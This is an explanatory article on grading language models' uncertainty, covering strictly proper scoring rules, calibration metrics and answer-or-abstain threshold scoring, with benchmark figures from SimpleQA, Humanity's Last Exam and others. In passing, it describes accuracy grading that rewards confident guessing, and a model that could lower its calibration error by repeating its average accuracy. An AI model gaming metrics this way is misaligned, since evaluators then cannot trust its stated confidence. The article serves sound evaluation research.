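# Strictly proper scoring rules and answer-or-abstain threshold scoring for language models

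## The three things an evaluation can grade

Strictly proper scoring rules and answer-or-abstain threshold scoring are two ways to grade how a language model handles uncertainty about its own answers. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Developers and outside testers compare models using evaluations, or benchmarks, which consist of a fixed set of questions and a grader (a program, a person or another model) that marks each answer correct or wrong. The main figure reported is usually accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. Accuracy doesn't account for doubt, so a model that writes a false name with complete confidence gets the same zero as one that writes "I don't know", although the false name is worse for most readers. Researchers call plausible false statements like this hallucinations, and much of the interest in both methods comes from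 the hope of reducing them.

A single question can illustrate what an evaluation can grade. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One of them is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The model has to write a name because it isn't given a list of options. The reference answer is Michio Sugeno.

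An evaluation can grade the answer by checking whether the reply contains the right name. If the prompt also asks for a probability, the evaluation can grade the stated confidence. A model might write "Michio Sugeno, 80%", and over many questions such probabilities may turn out too high or too low. Finally, the evaluation can grade the decision to answer at all, since the model could have abstained by giving a reply that commits to no answer, such as "I don't know".

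A model can do well on one of the three, its answer, its confidence or its decision to answer or abstain, and badly on another. It may be right at 30% confidence or wrong at 95%, and it may abstain on a question that it would have got right. SimpleQA's grader, a prompted ChatGPT model, records the answer and the decision by marking each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. It gives no credit for hedging. When the correct answer is one football player, a reply that names him and adds that a second player may have scored too, "but I am not totally sure", counts as incorrect.

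### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Let p be the chance that the grader will mark the model's answer correct. Under accuracy, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. Answering therefore earns p points on average, so it is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a stranger's birthday, where a blind guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses will on average get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and it will outrank a model that always abstains.

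Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Suppose the grader gives only 0 or 1, gives 0 to every abstention, and accepts at least one of a finite number of possible responses. Even if the model is unsure which response the grader will accept, the chances of acceptance must sum to at least 1 across all the responses. At least one response therefore has a chance above zero, which gives it a higher expected score than any abstention.

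The proof concerns only the score. The paper argues that the incentive reaches the models through developers, who choose data, architectures and algorithms by benchmark results and so end up selecting for guessing. That seems plausible to the extent that the benchmarks they watch grade this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks, and only one, WildBench, offered even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

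Models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported SimpleQA results, without web access, for o4-mini and its successor GPT-5-mini (gpt-5-thinking-mini in the card). o4-mini was slightly more accurate, at 24% against 22%, but it answered 75% of the questions wrongly, against 26% for GPT-5-mini. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom have worked at OpenAI, later ran both models again. They first used the plain questions, then added an instruction that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

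| SimpleQA run | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Repeat, plain questions | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Repeat, plain questions | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Repeat, instruction to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Repeat, instruction to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

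When the models are instructed to guess, their order on accuracy flips. So o4-mini led on the plain questions because it was more willing to guess, and these figures give no sign that it knew more. The same rows also give a rough estimate of how often GPT-5-mini would have been right on the questions it skipped. With the instruction, it answered about 62 more questions in every hundred and got about 6 more right, which puts p at around 9% for the skipped questions. The estimate is rough because the instruction may also have changed some of its other answers. A user who pressed for answers to the skipped questions would have received nine or ten false answers for each true one, and accuracy would have risen.

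Both models are now old, but rankings by accuracy still differ from rankings that penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, runs a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. Its index gives 1 point for a correct answer, subtracts 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for an abstention (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In April 2026, GPT-5.5 ranked first on accuracy, at 57%, but third on the index with 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on accuracy, at 67%, while GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the index, though by only 44 to 43.

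Published "hallucination rates" do not all use the same denominator. OpenAI reports wrong answers as a share of all questions, while Artificial Analysis reports them as a share of wrong answers and abstentions combined. On OpenAI's 2025 figures, GPT-5-mini's rate is 26% by OpenAI's method and 33% by Artificial Analysis's, and o4-mini's is 75% and 99%.

### Calibration and discrimination

An evaluation can grade stated confidence on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. It discriminates well if it tends to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the absolute levels.

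Each has a standard measure. Expected calibration error (ECE), the measure for calibration, sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The best possible ECE is 0. The usual measure for discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains it as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer, in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 when confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 when every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

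Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It might attach confidence to those answers in the following three ways, where each stated confidence value is its own bin.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% on the 60 correct answers, 90% on the 40 wrong ones | 0.39 | 1 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 correct), 30% on the other 50 (15 correct) | 0 | 0.81 |

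The constant 60% is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. The 95-and-90 pattern perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones but is badly calibrated. A reader who trusts anything above 75% would accept all 100 answers, 40 of them wrong. A cutoff at 92% would remove every error, but the reader would need graded answers to find that cutoff. Only the 90-and-30 pattern is both calibrated and informative, though it still gives some wrong answers high confidence.

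Something close to the constant pattern occurs in practice. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) studied five small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, they compared verbal confidence (labels such as "fairly confident", converted to probabilities) with agreement among ten sampled answers. Verbal confidence had the lower ECE, 0.037 against 0.070, but it looked well calibrated largely because it stayed near the base rate. Agreement had twice the resolution, a measure of how far accuracy differs from one confidence level to the next, so anyone choosing between the two by ECE alone would have picked the less useful signal.

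A model can also be well calibrated however often it hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that is always right and always states 0% has the largest possible error. Calibration grades only the stated confidence, so it has to be reported with a grade for the answers themselves.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

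A model's confidence score can come from three main sources. The model can write a number, as when Wei and colleagues asked for a best guess along with a confidence percentage. The score can also come from token probabilities, which the model assigns to each successive piece of text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean over the answer's tokens so that long answers do not score lower merely because of their length. In a variant called P(True), the evaluator shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of the token for "true". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses P(True) alongside written scores. The third source is agreement between repeated samples. Wei and colleagues put the same question to a model 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as its confidence. This takes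 many times more computation, and the score is coarse when there are few samples.

These sources are not interchangeable. Written confidence figures tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per training question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and confidence was also concentrated at high values among the wrong answers. Token probabilities depend on the surrounding text. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it. Average token confidence was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers also changed (AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76), so rescaling the numbers would not remove the difference.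 Anyone claiming that a model is well calibrated therefore needs to report the source of the confidence figure and the prompt.

A model's decision to answer may not follow from the confidence it states. Ghosh and colleagues also let their models answer or pass, with 1 point for a correct answer, 2 points off for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. Answering has a higher expected score than passing when the chance of being right exceeds two in three. When asked for their confidence from 0 to 100, the same models wrote 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet they passed in 26.8% of those cases. For small models, at least, grading the stated confidence and grading the decision measure different behaviour, though larger models may be more consistent.

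### Notation and signs

The correctness probability, p, is the actual chance that the grader marks the model's answer to a question of this kind correct. A single answer is either right or wrong, so estimating p requires a group of similar questions or repeated samples. The stated confidence, q, is the probability of being correct that the model reports with its answer. Unlike p, q can be read directly from the output, and the two may differ.

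The threshold, t, is the correctness probability above which answering earns more than abstaining. Plain accuracy has t = 0. A penalty of 1 point per error gives t = 0.5, and a penalty of 3 points gives t = 0.75. In general, the penalty is t/(1−t). Wei and colleagues call this penalty p, and Kalai and colleagues call it L.

Scores also differ in whether higher or lower is better. The Brier score and the log score are losses, so lower is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Higher is better for the threshold score, which is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and minus the penalty for an error. Higher is also better for the joint score, which is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the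 Brier score of the answer's stated confidence.

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the model states a confidence q along with its answer, and its expected score is best only when q equals p. Under answer-or-abstain threshold scoring, the penalty for errors makes answering worthwhile only when p is above the threshold t.

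## Strictly proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Here the probability is the stated confidence q, and the outcome is the grader's verdict on the answer. The rule therefore needs two parts, a loss for each q when the answer is correct and a loss for each q when it is wrong. If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected loss from stating q is

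p × (loss at q if correct) + (1 − p) × (loss at q if wrong).

A scoring rule is proper if, for every p, no report has a lower expected loss than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. Gneiting and Raftery give the definition for forecasts of any kind of quantity in their 2005 technical report, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, but they maximize rewards, whereas this section minimizes losses. The report became their 2007 article of the same title in the Journal of the American Statistical Association. They trace the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy, and the idea to at least I. J. Good in 1952.

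Some natural-looking scores are not strictly proper. Suppose the loss is the distance between q and the outcome, which is 1 − q for a correct answer and q for a wrong one. The expected loss is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which equals p + (1 − 2p)q. This is linear in q, so the best report is 100% if p is above one half and 0% if p is below it. A model that is right 60% of the time would do best by reporting 100%. Gneiting and Raftery find a similar fault in the linear score for continuous quantities, which rewards a forecaster for putting too much probability on the most likely values.

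A score can also be proper without being strictly proper. For example, a score might treat any q above 50% as a prediction that the answer is correct and any q below 50% as a prediction that it is wrong, with a loss of 1 when the prediction fails. At p = 0.6, every report above 50% has an expected loss of 0.4. No report does better than the honest 60%, but 51% and 99% do equally well, so the score gives no reason to choose 60% over them.

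In this definition, p can be either the model's belief or the actual frequency of the outcome. When p is the model's belief, strict propriety rewards honesty, because a model whose belief that it is right is 60% minimizes its expected loss by reporting 60%. When p is the actual frequency, the loss measures the quality of the report, and the report that matches the frequency has the lowest average loss. A model that reports its actual belief of 90% but is right 60% of the time is therefore honest but still scores poorly.

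### The Brier score

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that forecasters tailored their forecasts to whatever verification system their superiors used, a practice he called hedging or "playing the system". *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score for probability forecasts that would remove the temptation to do this.

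For a stated confidence q, the loss is (1 − q)² if the answer is correct and q² if it is wrong. The expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Multiplying out gives p − 2pq + pq² + q² − pq². The two pq² terms cancel and leave q² − 2pq + p. Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on the report q. The first term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Only q = p minimizes the expected loss, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

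The first term, (q − p)², is the loss from misreporting, and the second, p(1 − p), is the loss that remains when the model reports p exactly. The second term is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A model that accurately reports a low p therefore also gets a low loss, which is a problem when the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence.

Brier's original formula adds the squared errors over every possible class, so for rain it counts both the error on "rain" and the equal error on "no rain". It ranges from 0 to 2 and, for two outcomes, is exactly twice the version used here. Evaluations with several answer options may use either convention, so readers should check which one applies before comparing scores.

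### The log score

The log score is −ln q if the answer is correct and −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. Its expected value is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

For p strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of this expression with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected loss is lowest only at q = p. If p is 1, the expected loss is −ln q, which is lowest only at q = 1, and the same argument covers p = 0. The log score is therefore strictly proper too.

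An honest report leaves an expected loss of −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is the Shannon entropy of the outcome, a standard measure of uncertainty. Subtracting it from the expected loss at q gives the price of misreporting:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It has the same role as (q − p)² in the Brier score.

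### One answer scored at several confidence levels

Suppose a model gets 60% of a certain kind of question right, so p = 0.6. If it reports 60% confidence, its Brier loss is 0.16 when the answer is correct and 0.36 when it is wrong, for an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If it reports 90%, the loss is only 0.01 when the answer is correct but 0.81 when it is wrong, and the expected loss rises to 0.33. The table adds other reports and, for contrast, the improper distance score.

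| Stated confidence | Distance (improper) | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.865 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| 90% | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.984 |
| 99% | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.848 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | infinite |

Both proper scores are lowest at 60%, while the distance score keeps falling until the forecast reaches 100%. The Brier score gives the same loss at 30% and 90%, which are equally far from the true probability. The log score gives a higher loss at 90% than at 30%, and the difference grows quickly as the higher forecast approaches 100%.

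The Brier score and the log score penalize confident wrong answers very differently. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence has a loss of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.61 under the log score. At 100% confidence, the losses are 1 and infinity. The Brier loss can never exceed 1, so it is nearly the same at both confidence levels. Under the log score, one wrong answer at 100% confidence makes the average loss over the whole evaluation infinite, however good the other answers are.

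Models do write "100%", so anyone using the log score on written confidence needs a cap, such as treating everything above 99% as 99%. All reports between 99% and 100% then receive the same loss, so the rule remains proper but is no longer strictly proper in that range. The cap also affects the average loss. A wrong answer at 100% receives a loss of 4.6 with a cap of 99% and 6.9 with a cap of 99.9%, so log scores from evaluations with different caps are not comparable.

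The log score's heavy penalty for confident errors is useful when small differences near certainty matter. A model that is right 99% of the time and claims 99.9% understates its error rate by a factor of ten, which adds 0.00008 to its expected Brier score and 0.014 to its expected log score. A model that is right 50% of the time and claims 50.9% is also off by 0.9 points, but this adds the same 0.00008 to its expected Brier score and only 0.00016 to its expected log score. The log score's penalty is therefore almost 90 times as large near certainty. This makes the log score more suitable when somebody will rely on high-confidence answers without checking them. For routine comparisons of models that write round percentages, the Brier score is easier to use because a single answer can't dominate it.

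### How many strictly proper rules there are

A simple construction produces infinitely many strictly proper rules. Let H(p) be the expected loss of an honest report when the chance of being correct is p. H(p) is p(1 − p) for the Brier score and the entropy for the log score. For a fixed report q, the expected loss is a straight line in p, running from the wrong-answer loss at p = 0 to the correct-answer loss at p = 1. Strict propriety requires this line to touch the curve H at p = q and lie above it everywhere else. The tangent to H at q does this when H is strictly concave, meaning that it bends downwards along its whole length.

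Any strictly concave curve H therefore gives a strictly proper rule. The loss is H(q) + (1 − q)H′(q) for a correct answer and H(q) − qH′(q) for a wrong one, where H′ is the slope of H. If H(q) = q(1 − q), the slope is 1 − 2q and the two losses are (1 − q)² and q², so the rule is the Brier score.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits John McCarthy with a general characterization of proper scoring rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and describes how Leonard Savage made scoring rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of Savage's result and extend it to forecasts of any kind. They also report Savage's finding that if claiming q when the truth is p must always add as much expected loss as claiming p when the truth is q, then with two outcomes the penalty must be proportional to (q − p)². This makes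 the Brier score essentially the only choice. The log score doesn't meet this condition, because claiming 90% when the truth is 60% adds 0.311 to the expected loss, while claiming 60% when the truth is 90% adds 0.226.

Every rule built this way is proper, so propriety alone is not enough to choose between them. Choosing one means deciding how much errors matter at different confidence levels, and averaging over answer-or-abstain thresholds makes that weighting explicit.

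### The parts of an average Brier score

Calibration alone does not make confidence figures useful, as Brier pointed out. He examined 85 rain forecasts and found that the stated probabilities had some relation to how often it rained, though the forecaster needed to adjust his scale. But Brier added that even a good match would not show how useful the forecasts were. Their usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0% or 100%, because those are more helpful for deciding what to do.

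An exact split of the Brier score captures both points. Sort a model's answers into groups that share the same stated confidence. Suppose group k holds a share w of all the answers, with stated confidence q_k and accuracy a_k. The algebra from the proof applies within the group, with a_k in place of p, so the group's average Brier score is (q_k − a_k)² + a_k(1 − a_k). The average over all groups, weighted by w, is then

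average of (q_k − a_k)² − average of (a_k − a)² + a(1 − a),

where a is the model's overall accuracy. The first term measures miscalibration and is zero when each group's accuracy matches its stated confidence. The second term is resolution, the spread of the groups' accuracies around the overall figure. It enters with a minus sign, so separating right answers from wrong ones lowers the loss. The last term depends only on overall accuracy, and changing the confidence figures cannot affect it.

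The previous section described three ways a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly might assign confidence to its answers. In all three, a = 0.6, so the last term is 0.24.

| Stated confidence | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 95% on the 60 correct answers, 90% on the 40 wrong ones | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
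| 90% on 50 answers (45 correct), 30% on the other 50 (15 correct) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0 |

A model that states its average accuracy as its confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so its penalty is the full 0.24. The model that sorts its answers into a 90% group and a 30% group is equally well calibrated, but its penalty is only 0.15.

The middle row has the worst Brier score of the three despite its perfect separation. Relabelling 95% as 100% and 90% as 0% would reduce that score to zero. The bad score is fair for a reader who uses the numbers as given, but resolution is the better guide for a developer who can rescale them before anybody sees them. It makes sense to publish both parts along with the total.

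The last term also makes raw Brier scores hard to compare between models of different accuracy, or between easy and hard sets of questions. Meteorologists address this with skill scores, which rescale the result so that a reference forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. With the constant forecast as the reference, the three rows score 0, −0.36 and 0.38. But Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the original score is proper, because the reported forecast can affect the rescaling as well as the loss. Murphy showed in 1973 that for the Brier score the gain from exploiting this becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. It is probably safe to ignore in an evaluation with thousands of questions, as long as the questions are independent.

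### Why expected calibration error is different

In the notation above, expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of |q_k − a_k|, weighted by w. It measures only miscalibration, using absolute rather than squared differences, and has no resolution term. The first and last rows of the table therefore both have an ECE of zero, although their Brier scores differ.

A model trained or selected to lower its ECE could therefore succeed by learning a rough estimate of its average accuracy and repeating it. In Brier's example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, so the best constant forecast was 30%. On his doubled scale, that forecast scores 0.42, a constant 20% scores 0.44, and the forecaster's varied forecasts scored 0.19. The constant 20% forecast would have had an ECE of only 0.10, even though it gives no information about which occasions would be wet.

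On small samples, ECE can be lower for a less informative model. For example, a model might give 100 answers, ten in each of ten bins, with true chances of being right that run from 5% to 95% in even steps across the bins. Even if the model reports these chances exactly, ten answers are too few for the accuracy in each bin to match them closely, and chance alone will give it an ECE of about 0.10. If the same model reports 50% on every answer, all 100 fall into one bin, the chance errors mostly cancel, and the expected ECE drops to about 0.03. Under a strictly proper score, reporting 50% on every answer would instead raise the expected loss.

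ECE remains useful as a diagnostic. It can be read in percentage points, so an ECE of 0.39 is easy to explain. A large value is clear evidence that readers should not take the confidence figures literally, but a small value means little without a measure of discrimination or a Brier score beside it.

### The calibration error of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best-known benchmark that reports calibration alongside accuracy. It has 2,500 difficult academic questions, about a quarter of them multiple-choice and the rest with short exact answers. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how it works in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The prompt asks the model for an explanation, then an answer, then a confidence score between 0% and 100% for that answer. A second model, o3-mini,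 compares the answer with the reference answer and copies out the confidence score, or enters 100 if it finds none.

The published figure is a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. Like ECE, it compares average confidence with accuracy in bins and weights each bin by its number of answers, but it squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root. Squaring gives large gaps more weight than they have in ECE. The developers use the code from Hendrycks and colleagues' *PixMix* (2022) and, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, which hosts the leaderboard, keep its default settings. A model with 25% accuracy that wrote 25% on every question would have an error close to zero on both measures, even though its confidence would not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

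The published calibration errors are far from zero, and they set a lower bound on the Brier score. The average of the squared errors in a bin can't be smaller than the square of their average, so a model's Brier score on HLE must be at least the square of its calibration error. The last column of the table gives the Brier score the model would have received if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

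| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score is at least | Brier score of a constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The confidence figures from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored worse than giving the same confidence for every answer would have, no matter how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. The published numbers for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro don't include resolution, so they aren't enough to determine whether the same is true of those models.

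On Scale Labs' leaderboard in late 2026, the first-placed system had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39%. Much of the improvement from GPT-4o's 89% calibration error could come from accuracy alone. A model that always claims 100% confidence has a calibration error of about 100% minus its accuracy, which is 97% for GPT-4o and 45% for the leader. The leader's 39% is therefore not much better than it would get by always claiming 100%. The second-placed system is an exception. Its accuracy of 46.5% is practically the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, but its calibration error is 20%, compared with Gemini's 51%. The two are next to each other on the leaderboard because it ranks by accuracy.

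The developers' selection of questions makes overconfidence look worse than it would on an ordinary mixture. They accepted an exact-answer question only if every model in their screening set got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one got it right. The screening set included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. Even if one of these models is right on 80% of the questions where it states 80%, it will look badly overconfident when tested only on the questions it failed. This effect should be weaker for later models, which played no part in the selection, so their errors of 38% to 51% are better evidence of overconfidence than GPT-4o's 89%.

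The grader records a missing confidence score as 100%. If a model abstains by replying "I don't know" without a percentage, the reply counts as wrong because it doesn't match the reference answer, and it enters the calibration figure as an error made with full confidence. The same reply with "0%" attached would count as wrong at 0% confidence, which is perfect calibration.

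## Answer-or-abstain scoring with a confidence threshold

Humanity's Last Exam gives a model no reason to decline a question, whereas threshold scoring scores an abstention higher than a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold chosen by the evaluator. The evaluator needs to know only whether the model answered and whether the answer was correct, so the model doesn't have to state a probability.

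### The break-even point

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being correct. Its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Writing both terms over 1 − t gives (p − pt − t + pt)/(1 − t). The two pt terms cancel, which leaves

(p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it. Abstaining scores 0, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering when p is above t and abstaining when p is below it. At p = t, both choices have the same expected score.

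An evaluator can also choose a penalty of L points first, which sets the threshold at L/(1 + L). The table gives the expected score of answering at four common thresholds.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

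A model that is right 80% of the time on a type of question should answer at the first three thresholds. At t = 0.9 it should abstain, because each answer would lose one point on average.

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang proposed thresholds like these for language models in a 2025 preprint from OpenAI. The preprint gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but the correct value is 0.75/0.25 = 3, which their 2026 *Nature* paper uses. A penalty of 2 corresponds to t = 2/3. If an evaluation used the preprint's penalty of 2 and told a model to answer only above 75% confidence, a model with a 70% chance of being right would abstain and score 0, although answering would score 0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 points on average.

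### Paying for abstention instead

The *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues also describes a version without penalties, in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t. Answering then earns p on average and abstaining earns t, so the break-even point is again p = t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this version into the one with penalties. A correct answer stays at 1, an abstention goes from t to 0, and an error goes from 0 to −t/(1 − t). Because the rescaling is the same for every score, the two versions create the same incentives and rank models in the same order at any one threshold.

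The published numbers can look very different, though. At t = 0.9, a model that abstains on every question scores 0.9 in the version that gives credit for abstaining and 0 in the version that penalizes wrong answers. A gap of 0.02 between two models in the first version is a gap of 0.2 in the second. Anyone who averages results over several thresholds needs to say which version they used, because the highest thresholds dominate the average in the version with penalties.

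Kalai and colleagues preferred prompts that offer credit for abstaining because the incentive is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. In a small side test, prompts worded in terms of penalties gave similar performance.

### Chow's rule and negative marking

The idea is much older than language models. Kalai and colleagues cite C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which concerns programs that sort patterns into classes and may reject a pattern instead of classifying it. Under Chow's rule, the program picks the most probable class if its probability p is high enough and otherwise rejects the pattern. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, d for a rejection and 0 for a correct classification. Classifying has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so rejecting is better when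 p is below 1 − d. This is the threshold rule with t = 1 − d, so t = 0.9 means penalizing an abstention a tenth as much as an error.

Raising the threshold lowers the number of errors and raises the number of rejections, which is the tradeoff in Chow's title. The engineer who builds such a program computes the class probabilities and applies the cutoff directly. In a language model evaluation, the model usually decides whether to answer while writing its reply, and the evaluator may never see a probability. The model can apply the right cutoff only if it has some estimate of p and the value of t.

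Exams with negative marking put human candidates in the same position. The preprint lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC tests of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE in the United States. These exams state the marking scheme in their instructions, so candidates can work out when to guess.

The thresholds in such schemes can be low. On a question with five options, deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer gives t = 0.2, which is exactly the chance that a blind guess is right. This removes the gain from random guessing, but a candidate who can rule out even one option should still guess. A question that needs a written name or date has no such natural threshold, because a blind guess is almost always wrong. The evaluator has to choose t by deciding how bad an error is compared with no answer.

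### Stating the threshold in the prompt

How bad an error is depends on who is asking and why. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a wrong weight limit for an elevator. They also note that OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, only ranks a correct answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer. Every threshold strictly between 0 and 1 fits that ranking. If the question doesn't state a threshold, a model that has to infer one may make a sensible choice and still lose points because the evaluator had a different threshold in mind.

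Their remedy is the open rubric, an evaluation whose prompt tells the model how errors and abstentions are scored. For a penalty of 1, the prompt could say that correct answers receive 1 point and incorrect ones −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. The instruction to guess in their repeat of SimpleQA was an open rubric with t = 0. According to the preprint, Wu and colleagues (2025) had already used prompts that state penalties. Most earlier work applied the penalty when scoring without telling the model.

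When the threshold t is stated, one policy can be best at every t. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 60% on each of another 30, and 20% on each of the remaining 30. The table shows the expected total score for three fixed policies and for one that follows the stated threshold.

| Policy | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
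| Answer all 100 questions | 62 | 24 | −52 | −280 |
| Answer the 70 with p of 60% or more | 56 | 42 | 14 | −70 |
| Answer only the 40 with p of 95% | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |
| Answer when p is above the stated t | 62 | 42 | 32 | 20 |

The model has the same knowledge in every row. Each fixed policy does best at some threshold and worse at others, so a ranking of models with fixed policies depends on the evaluator's choice of t. Only the policy in the last row gets the best total in every column, and a model can follow it only if it is told t. Stating t also makes disputes about the right threshold less important. The preprint argues that grading can be objective even if the stated thresholds are somewhat arbitrary or random, because every model gets the same information.

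The preprint uses the term "behavioral calibration" for abstaining exactly when p is below the stated threshold, although its definition mistakenly reverses the inequality. An evaluator can check for this behaviour without asking the model for a numerical confidence, by running the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of correct and wrong answers. The *Nature* paper also includes an experiment in which Kalai and colleagues ran four models at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

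Kalai and colleagues want developers of existing benchmarks, including practical ones such as SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, to adopt open rubrics because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on the main leaderboards. A good result on a new test would do little to help a model that scores lower on all the familiar ones because it abstains. This account of the incentives seems right, but the proposal depends on leaderboards publishing scores at positive thresholds as prominently as plain accuracy.

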